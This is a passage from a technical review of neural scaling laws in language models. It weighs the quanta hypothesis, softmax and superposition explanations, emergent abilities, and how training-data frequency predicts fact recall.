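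Both versions of the forecast also assume that a network can learn each skill independently of the others. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines Hutter's long tail of features with rules nested in such a hierarchy.

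### Skills that never arrive

Suppose that a network never learns one quantum in every M, perhaps because its design makes them impossible, and learns all the others in order. Say the missing ones are numbers M, 2M, 3M and so on. After the network has reached rank n, the loss that more data can still remove comes from the learnable quanta beyond n. These make up a fraction (M − 1)/M of the tail, so this part of the loss is

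(1 − 1/M) × Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ∝ n^(-a)

The missing quanta don't change the exponent. They only multiply the part of the curve that is still falling by a constant and raise the floor, which rises because the loss on their tokens never goes away. The floor rises by Δ × M^-(a+1), or about 4.5 percent of Δ if the network misses every tenth quantum (M = 10) and a is 0.35.

Neither change would expose the missing skills, because researchers estimate both the floor and the constant by fitting the curve. A network that lacked a tenth of all skills would still produce a normal scaling law, and the law would look the same if it lacked a different tenth. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the average curve which skills are absent, or which ones a bigger model will still lack. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use smooth scaling as evidence that a particular ability will appear.

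### Testing the exponents

The theory makes one prediction about the average that researchers can check without identifying any skills. It predicts the data exponent from the parameter exponent, because the same constant a determines both.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues noted that the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported for the Chinchilla models were slightly closer to the theory's prediction than to being equal. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to 240 of the original results and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26. The parameter exponent's standard error of 0.02 shifts that prediction by only about 0.01, so the refitted exponents are now much closer to being equal than to what the theory predicts.

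| Models | Parameter exponent | Predicted for data or steps | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 (data) |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 (data) |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 (data) |
| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (steps) |

The theory's predictions have missed in both directions. In Kaplan and colleagues' models and the refitted Chinchilla curve, the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, which the theory doesn't allow. Pythia's loss fell more slowly during training than predicted. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and concluded that the results were too messy to support or refute the theory. That conclusion was fair at the time, but the Chinchilla refit makes the theory's record look worse.

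Even a good match would have been weak evidence for discrete skills, because Havrilla and Liao's geometric theory, which contains no skills, predicts the same relation between the exponents when a equals 2/d.

The theory is also easy to adjust when its predictions don't match the data. Suppose rarer quanta need fewer examples, so the threshold falls as k^-0.4. The predicted data exponent then rises from 0.26 to about 0.37, in line with the refit, and networks still learn the quanta in order of frequency. This is consistent with all three hypotheses. But the millionth quantum would need only about 1/250 as many examples as the first, so a forecast that used a single threshold would be badly wrong.

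Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the theory differently, by varying parameters and data together. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text many times. The standard Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that extra data helps small and large models equally. In these experiments, extra data helped the large models more.

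The theory of quanta leads one to expect this. Parameters and data both limit the number of skills a network can learn, so a small network that is already full has little use for more text. Xu and colleagues used a formula in which the two limits combine:

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(a+1)))^a

U is the number of different tokens. The theory determines what happens when either resource is unlimited, but the way of combining these two cases is a choice made for convenience. This law has four constants to fit, one fewer than Chinchilla's, and its typical error was less than half as large (0.013 nats against 0.027). It also predicted the losses at 400 million tokens better when Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to the smaller datasets. Adding a fifth constant, which adjusts how sharply the law changes from one limit to the other, lowered the error on that prediction further, to 0.006 nats.

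This is the theory's best support from average losses, because a formula with fewer constants made better predictions. It is weaker evidence for the skills themselves, because a law in which parameters and data interact may be better whatever the reason for the interaction. *Skaling* (2026), which combines exponents like Chinchilla's with an interaction like the one in Kaplan and colleagues' work, also beats the Chinchilla formula in most of its tests.

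The fitted values of a are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues got 0.14 from their own models and 0.50 from an earlier set of results by Kim and colleagues, although both groups took their text from DCLM-Pool. If a describes how often the text calls for each skill, the two values ought to be similar. Instead, the ratio between the frequencies of the first and thousandth skills differs by a factor of 12 between the two fits. The fitted floors also differ, at 0.23 and 2.32 nats, and the lower one is hard to believe when Besiroglu and colleagues put the floor for the Chinchilla models at 1.82. With so few model sizes, lowering both the floor and a probably changes the quality of the fit very little. The mismatch would then not count against the theory, but nobody would be able to infer the frequencies of skills from curves like these.

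Individual tokens don't easily settle the question either. The theory can accommodate a sudden drop in a model's loss on a token, because the token could be monogenic, or a gradual decline, because it could be polygenic. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they allowed that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply. In the January 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud acknowledged that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis.

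## Do scaling laws really come from the data?

The theories based on geometry, text statistics and discrete skills all attribute the slope of the loss curve to the training data. If the slope comes instead from the network's design or the training process, a data theory could match a loss curve by coincidence, and the match would be little evidence of which skills a model has. Several recent studies make this a serious possibility.

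### Scaling laws from random walks

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests the premise on data without power laws. The researchers built a random graph of 8,192 points, called nodes, and about 53,000 links, with every possible link equally likely. They generated random walks, each of which starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbor. They treated each node as a token and each walk as a sentence, and trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next node.

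There is little to learn here except each node's list of neighbors. The average node has 13, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of about 2.6 nats. All nodes are roughly equally common, and the correlation between two tokens falls exponentially with distance, much faster than a power law.

The loss above the floor followed power laws anyway, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves with the same number of constants had squared errors about 7 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data. So a scaling law doesn't require power laws in the data, though they might still develop in the network's internal activations. Counting each node's observed steps would give a data exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly than that with more data, which suggests something about how they learn held them back.

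The researchers then moved toward real language in stages, using the same network design and much the same training recipe. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token based only on the one before it. More complex text came from transformers with one and two layers.

| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
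| Bigram text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data clearly affect the slope. But the parameter exponents for bigram text and the random graph are almost the same, even though bigram text has the long tail of rare tokens found in real language and the graph does not. The big drop came when the text gained structure that spans more than two tokens. Graph size matters too, since a graph with about 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68.

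The exponents also depend on the training recipe. The web-text figures come from a recipe that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates as networks get wider. With a more standard recipe, and a different batch size and context length, two-layer networks had a parameter exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.51 on the same kind of text.

### An exponent of one-third

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the exponent for training time is 1/3 for a very wide range of data. They trace this to softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the token's score. A model can therefore be nearly certain of one token only if that token's score is far above the rest, so training has to make the scores large.

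The derivation is easiest to follow in the version by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Suppose a model already ranks the tokens correctly, and only the overall size of its scores, β, still has to grow. Take an input with two serious candidates, where the better one is certain to be right. If their scores differ by β × Δ, the loss is

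ln(1 + e^(-βΔ))

This is 0.69 nats for an exact tie and only 0.007 nats once βΔ reaches 5. So the only inputs that still contribute much are near-ties, where Δ is smaller than roughly 1/β. If the data contain near-ties of every degree of closeness, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the steepness of the loss, which is proportional to 1/β²:

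dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3), and L ∝ 1/β ∝ τ^(-1/3)

Here τ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. Halving this part of the loss requires doubling β, which takes eight times the training time. When a model is trained on each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent should also be about 1/3.

The data still need right answers that are nearly certain, or "peaked", and inputs varied enough to include near-ties. When Liu, Liu and colleagues made the targets flat, the loss fell much faster and no longer followed a power law. When they gave a small network peaked targets and built power laws into its data, the exponent was still 1/3.

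A separate group, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), included the noise from training on random batches in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They derived the same exponent for both the loss and the error rate. They warn that uncertain labels can hide the law, which is a concern for text because several next tokens are often plausible. Liu, Liu and colleagues estimate that text is predictable enough for the law to appear. Its average uncertainty is at most 1.69 nats, equivalent to a choice among about five equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

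The measurements are encouraging. When the researchers fitted the losses of Pythia and OLMo models during training, the exponents were close to 1/3. The curves for Pythia models of different sizes also fell onto one line after they subtracted a floor from each, but this result is less impressive because they had to estimate each floor from the curve itself.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore offer better evidence from inside the models. Transformers also use softmax in their attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier token gets. Late in the training of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads kept growing roughly as τ^(1/3), while the scores in the output layer had stopped growing. They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's raw output scores, which removed the output softmax from the loss. Some attention scores still grew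 at about the predicted rate, and the loss curve ended in a power-law tail with an exponent near 1/3. None of the data theories predicts this growth in scores. However, it appeared in only some of the heads, and the training experiment used one small model.

### Too many features for the available dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a different cause for the scaling law in model size. A language model represents each token or concept, which the paper calls a feature, as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions, m, is the model's width. The width is at most a few thousand. The model needs far more features than dimensions, so features have to share dimensions and interfere with one another. This sharing is called superposition.

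Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference, and the loss it causes should be proportional to 1/m.

Liu, Liu and Gore tested this with a toy network trained to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. A training setting let them control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the most frequent features each got their own dimension and the network didn't represent the rest. When the frequencies fell as k^-(a+1), the exponent for width was close to a, as in the theory of quanta. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for several very different frequency distributions. It rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very skewed (a greater than about 0.5).

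In four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla it was 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are a little below 1. Wider models are usually deeper too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of width. The overlaps between the models' token directions did shrink roughly in inverse proportion to width.

This account threatens onset forecasts more than the one-third law does. According to the theory of quanta, a small network has no room for rare skills, but under strong superposition it represents even rare features, with a lot of interference. Widening the network reduces the interference gradually, so no feature first appears at a particular width. A behavior could still appear suddenly on a test with a pass mark, but we couldn't predict when from the feature's frequency rank.

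Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the pieces together in a position paper:

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L_0

The term in ℓ, the number of layers, comes from layers averaging out one another's errors. A network's parameter count N is proportional to m² × ℓ, where m is the width. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), so the parameter exponent is also 1/3, close to the 0.34 and 0.35 from the two Chinchilla fits.

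Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis. The formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families well, though they left out early checkpoints and undertrained models, where they don't expect it to hold. For Pythia, the width and depth terms are based on only six models.

In this picture, the data affect only the floor, L_0, and the constant in the numerator of each fraction. Those effects can still be large in practice. If c_τ is 10 percent higher for one dataset than for another, a model needs 33 percent more training on the first to bring that part of the loss to the same level.

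### Do exponents differ between datasets?

Data theorists can point out that measured exponents differ between text datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted a steeper slope for TinyStories than for WikiText, and the slopes they measured in trained models roughly matched. Their suggestion is the reverse of Liu and Gore's: the dataset sets the exponent, and the network's design mostly changes the coefficient, at least among a broad class of deep networks.

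Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore object that ignoring the loss floor, as this analysis does, can make a slope look too shallow. That is a reasonable objection to the exponents, but it doesn't explain why the curves for different context lengths lined up after rescaling, which the one-third law doesn't predict.

Liu and Gore suggest that both sides could be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread fairly evenly over possible next tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later the predictions concentrate on a few tokens, and the exponent settles at 1/3. If so, the slope on a single dataset should steepen with more training. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the slope became slightly shallower on TinyStories and barely changed on WikiText, but their training sets were small and the limited context length may have affected the results.

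Most other comparisons change too many things at once. According to *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), earlier work found that programming code needs more data per parameter than ordinary language, but a different coefficient could produce that result with the same exponent. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) reports slopes on a single test set, AusLegal, that range from 0.071 for GPT-2 models to 0.103 for Qwen models, but those families differ in both training data and design. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) cites a cleaner comparison from particle physics, in which six classifiers learned the same task and their data exponents ranged from 0.037 to 0.105. Neither the data nor a single universal exponent can explain that spread.

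A better defense of the data theories is that they could be wrong about the exponent and still right about the order in which models learn skills. Softmax could set the slope of the average loss even if models learn common skills before rare ones. The one-third law doesn't include skills, so it can't predict when any of them will appear. But a theorist who uses this defense can no longer cite the loss curve as evidence and needs direct evidence about the order.

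### Why one line fits so many theories

On logarithmic axes, a power law has only a slope and a height, and most of the theories contain a quantity that can produce almost any slope. Each of these would give a data exponent of 1/3:

| Theory | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Quanta | Use frequencies that fall as k^-1.5 |
| Geometry, with an exponent of 4/d | An intrinsic dimension of 12 |
| Text statistics, γ/(2β) | A γ that is two-thirds of β |
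| Softmax | Peaked targets and varied inputs |

(The β in the third row is Cagnetta and colleagues' correlation exponent, not the size of the scores.)

The measured exponents also vary enough between fits that a theory can be quite wrong and still match one of them. The two Chinchilla fits disagree about the data exponent, and when *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted a separate curve for each model size, most values were between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. For Pythia, adding a floor to the fit nearly doubled the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues had used.

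Measuring the loss on individual skills would distinguish the theories much better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this with a toy experiment in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*. They trained networks on 1,024 features with known frequencies. Without superposition, the networks learned the features one after another, from the most common to the rarest. When all features were equally important, the exponent for training time was a/(a+1), as in the theory of quanta. With superposition, the losses on all the features fell together, and the exponent was about 1 whatever the frequencies. It was not 1/3, but these networks had no softmax. The average loss followed a power law in both cases.

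In a language model, the equivalent test would compare two skills of similar difficulty, one of which is needed 100 times less often in the training text. If the theory of discrete skills is right, the rare skill should show almost no progress until the model has trained for roughly 100 times as long as the common one needed. If superposition mixes the features as it did in the toy networks, both skills should start to improve at about the same time. Ideally, researchers would keep the network and training recipe fixed and set the frequencies themselves, because skills that are rare in ordinary text may also be harder.

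## Are skills in language models learned in discrete steps?

To find out whether language models learn skills suddenly or gradually, Michaud and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens rather than the average. They recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting token embeddings), on each of about 10 million tokens of test text.

The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. If the theory of quanta is right, the tokens with a single drop are monogenic (they depend on one quantum) and the others are polygenic, with each new quantum making the right answer somewhat more likely. For example, a model might at first give the word "saffron" in a paella recipe a probability of 1 in 10,000 (these numbers are invented). Learning that a noun comes next might raise the probability to 1 in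 1,000, learning that the text is a recipe to 1 in 50, and learning what goes into paella to 1 in 2. The loss would fall from 9.2 nats to 6.9, then 3.9, then 0.7. With enough quanta, these steps would look like a smooth decline.

The Pythia models' losses also didn't fall into two groups the way losses did in the artificial parity task, where a network had either solved a subtask or hadn't. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000.

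The theory can accommodate both gradual curves and sudden drops, so polygenicity could just be a way to protect it from contrary evidence. A gradual curve can be evidence against quanta only if researchers specify in advance which quanta a token needs and how big the steps should be.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) gives a proper test of whether skills are learned in discrete steps. A network was trained on 32 tasks, each of which combines two yes-or-no facts about a string of bits, one specific to that task and one shared with other tasks. The answer is "no" only if both facts are true. A network that has learned just one of the facts can be certain of the answer half the time, when that fact is false, and has to guess the rest of the time. A 50/50 guess has a loss of 0.69 nats, so the network's average loss should pause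 at half that, or about 0.35. On the task that the paper highlights, the loss paused very near that level and then dropped sharply when the network learned the shared fact. Nobody can yet calculate where the loss would pause in this way for a token of ordinary text.

### Looking for quanta inside a model

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly by comparing gradients. A token's gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on that token. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, so their gradients should be similar. The researchers computed gradients for 10,000 tokens using the smallest Pythia model and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity. They used only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a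 probability above 90 percent.

Many of the clusters made sense. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, usually for a consistent reason. A few grouped predictions that shared a more abstract pattern, such as continuing a numbered list, where the right token is a different number each time. But these clusters come from a fully trained model, so they can't show whether it learned to continue lists all at once.

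The cluster sizes give a rough check on the hypothesis that use frequencies follow a power law. Pythia's parameter exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of -1.08 when frequency is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with different numbers of clusters and measured a slope of -1.24 along the outer edge of the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured slope is consistent with the predicted one.

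That agreement is weak evidence. The loss exponent is the size of the slope minus 1, so the clusters give 0.24, with a range of at least 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 and the 0.35 from the refitted Chinchilla curve. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times the parameters at an exponent of 0.083, but only 18 times at 0.24. The sample is also skewed because it contains only tokens that a very small model predicts almost perfectly, and rare skills would hardly show up among them.

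*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) groups examples by how their losses change during training. Its method, POLCA, tracks these changes along separate directions in parameter space, so that the total doesn't obscure a sudden gain along one of them. In both arithmetic and English text, the paper finds groups of related examples with breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. This is more direct evidence of sudden learning than a cluster in a finished model. But grouping examples that improve together tends to make learning look more coordinated than it is for a typical token.

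Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a small transformer that had learned to write out numerals in English, such as 346 as "three hundred forty six". Their algorithm assumes each unit is either relevant or irrelevant to a prediction, but it doesn't require units to be learned suddenly. It found 13 candidate units. The transformer learned three of them almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the rest at separate times between about 250 and 1,500 training steps. A simplified model built from the units made the same top prediction as the transformer 85 percent of the time. However, number names follow a few rules, and the researchers haven't tested their approach on ordinary text or a large model.

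### Jumps that come from the scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. They examined the loss and several alternative scores, and concluded that these did not fully explain why such abilities appear or how to predict them.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^5:

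| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Raising accuracy on each digit from 50 to 60 percent adds 5 percentage points to accuracy on whole answers, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds 26. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a late, sudden jump when whole answers are marked right or wrong.

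Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, with addition and multiplication problems. When they scored the same outputs by counting the errors in each answer, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model got some whole answers right. They also reviewed a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the claims involved one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules, which give credit only for exactly matching the right answer or for giving the right option the highest probability. This figure means little unless a much smaller share of all the tests use those rules. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out sudden abilities in general.

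Where this explanation applies, forecasters can extrapolate the chance that the model gets each digit right, then raise it to the fifth power to predict how often all five will be right. The onset is still real for users, because they need every digit of the total to be correct.

Smooth scores can mislead too. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud gives the example of multiple-choice tests, where models first spread their probability over all the listed answers and only later favor the right one. Suppose there are four options, and a small model gives the correct letter a probability of 1 percent because it hasn't learned that a letter comes next. Once it has learned the format, it might give every letter 25 percent. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 nats to 1.4, but the model still does no better than guessing. Someone who extrapolated this decline would be forecasting how well models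 learn the format, not how well they choose the right answer. A better measure is the correct letter's share of the probability given to all four letters, which stays at 25 percent until the model starts to favor right answers.

### The same training with a different seed

Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a sharp drop in one token's loss could also be noise, because they had only one model of each size. One way to check is to train several models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. According to Michaud's essay, many tokens with a sharp drop in one run show partial progress in others.

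Partial progress on a token fits the theory poorly. If a token were monogenic, a different seed might move the drop in loss to a larger or smaller model, but each run should still have learned the token either fully or not at all. Partial progress suggests that many of the tokens whose loss seems to drop most sharply are polygenic, or that the model learns them gradually.

Other skills do look all-or-nothing across random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, but the most common score jumped. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at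 two attention heads per layer when they varied width, but most runs failed until the models were larger still.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no threshold, so the scoring method doesn't explain them. They also found two groups in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values with 80 different seeds, then retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they hadn't learned the answer format, and others scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. The loss on the questions also split into groups, but the loss on the training text as a whole did not. A model three times as large learned the format with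 every seed.

These copies shared most of their pretraining, so they may differ less than models trained separately from scratch. They differed mainly in their ability to use the answer format, which is a fairly simple skill.

Whether a network learns a skill all-or-nothing can depend on the network's size. In a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move the first one. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark", where only the main-auxiliary rule, the correct one, produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?" Most networks with six layers followed the correct rule every time, and a few never did. With three layers, the scores formed a single group around 70 percent.

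All this makes an onset harder to date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that no model below a certain size can learn a skill, and that the chance of learning it is 20 percent at that size, 50 percent at the next, 80 percent at the one after and 100 percent at the fourth. A developer who trains one model of each size has these chances of seeing the first success:

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Chance that the first success comes here |
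|---|---|---|
| Smallest capable size | 20% | 20% |
| 3 times as large | 50% | 40% |
| 9 times as large | 80% | 32% |
| 27 times as large | 100% | 8% |

Two developers using identical methods could thus report onsets that differ by a factor of 27 without either making a mistake. There is also a 10 percent chance that the skill appears in the smallest capable model but not in the next larger one. Testing a forecast properly therefore takes many runs at each model size, which nobody can afford for the largest models.

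Comparisons between published models are even harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Each model was trained only once, so random variation between training runs could also have contributed.

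### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Even when a score really jumps, the learning may be gradual. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a single parity task of the kind that Michaud and colleagues later combined into their artificial task. Here too, the error stays near chance for a long time and then falls quickly, as if the network had been trying combinations of bits at random until it found the right one.

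Several of their results are evidence against random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials no network did. When they retrained a network from the same starting weights on different examples, it took about the same time to learn, so the choice of examples mattered little. During the plateau, the weights kept moving steadily away from their starting values. Their mathematical analysis explains why. The gradient pushes slightly harder on the weights for the relevant bits than on the others, and training amplifies this difference until it is large enough to affect the answers. For an idealized network, they proved that the error stays at 49 percent or higher for nearly all the time before the network succeeds, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

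A network can therefore build up a quantum gradually in its weights, even though the quantum lowers the loss all at once. A developer who tracked the right quantity inside the network might see a jump coming, but only during training. The developer would also have to know what to track, which Barak and colleagues could work out because they knew exactly what the network had to learn.

Their experiments also show how much learning thresholds can differ between skills. Learning time grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with a larger exponent when more bits were relevant.

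Michaud's essay describes a weaker version of the quanta hypothesis, in which only some skills are discrete. This version fits the evidence better because it allows for both the two groups of networks in the addition experiment and the partial progress on ordinary tokens. But it explains less, because if gradual learning accounts for much of the fall in loss, the use frequencies of the discrete skills no longer determine the scaling exponent. A forecaster would also need to know in advance whether a skill is discrete, because a forecast from a learning threshold and a use frequency applies only to discrete skills.

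## Does training-data frequency predict when a model learns a fact or skill?

Dividing a learning threshold by a use frequency to make a forecast requires counting how often something appears in the training data, and facts are the easiest to count. A document that teaches a model where Dante was born will almost certainly mention both Dante and Florence. Researchers can search for documents that contain both names before training begins.

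### Counting documents about a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. They found these documents by running software that recognizes people, places and things over the training data of several model families. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 percent of questions right when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

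The number of relevant training documents probably causes the difference in accuracy between questions about common and rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on those questions fell, and it fell most on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Questions about rare facts also don't seem to be harder in themselves, because human annotators who could look at the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

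The counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. This hardly affects a trend that runs from 10 documents to 10,000, but a forecast that divides by the count could be wrong by a factor of three. A forecaster may not need the exact training set, though, because the order of the questions from rare to common was nearly the same across five public text collections, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

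*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints of an OLMo model and found that a fact's frequency in the training data already predicted whether the model could recall it at the early checkpoints. This relationship became stronger as training went on.

### Predicting recall from the training text

Kandpal and colleagues explained the accuracy of existing models. In *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance tried to predict recall using only information available before training. They spent $560,000 training models with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, so they knew what the training data contained. They then tested about 12,500 facts, wording each question in 20 ways.

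They argue that a count of shared appearances misses how specific the connection is. Nvidia's headquarters should be easier to recall than Apple's, because the word "Apple" turns up in so many unrelated contexts. Their score for a fact with subject s and answer o starts from

I = P(s,o) × ln[P(s,o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

P(s,o) is the share of paragraphs that mention both, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each one. In a hypothetical example, two companies each appear with their home city in one paragraph per million, and each city appears in one paragraph per 10,000. If one company appears in one paragraph per 1,000 and the other in one per 100,000, the rarer company's score is three times as high. The researchers put these scores on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and adjusted them for model size.

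The final score explained 84 to 86 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 68 to 75 percent for a plain count of shared appearances. These figures probably describe averages over groups of similar facts. The mean squared error was about 0.05, so the prediction for a single fact was typically off by about 22 percentage points, and with errors that large, no score could explain much more than 80 percent of the variation between individual facts. The researchers also fitted the line that converts scores to accuracy after testing the models, so the predictions were not made before training, even though all the inputs were available then.

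Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used an automated service to check whether the references were real and correct. For 16 models with known sizes, the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

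P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. Model size alone explained 42 percent of the variation, and adding S raised this to 60 percent. According to these coefficients, a model ten times as large does equally well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many papers. This comparison probably understates the value of repetition, because extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they couldn't count the repetitions directly.

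Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version, as expected if models learn facts roughly in order of frequency. But the improvement was gradual, and models often named a real paper with the wrong year or journal. Smith and colleagues suggest that larger models recall more because superposition causes less interference between their features. They fitted the curve afterward and say that their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

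### Exposure and capacity

Real facts differ in difficulty and wording, so the effect of repetition is hard to isolate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing short biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They controlled the number of exposures, meaning how many times a model saw each fact, usually in different words.

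They measured knowledge in bits. A fact with two equally likely values contains one bit, and a birth city chosen from 200 contains 7.6. The facts about each person total about 48 bits, not counting the name. After 1,000 exposures, models could store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, they could store about 1. A model with 100 million parameters could hold the facts about roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2 million after 100.

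There is no single number of exposures at which a model learns a fact. Whether 100 exposures are enough depends on how many other facts the model has to store and on the rest of the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, models trained with the junk stored 1.3 times less than models trained without it for only 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text cut the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token changed neither the number of exposures nor the size of the model, so a forecast based only on those two numbers would have missed a tenfold difference.

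### A threshold in the data mixture

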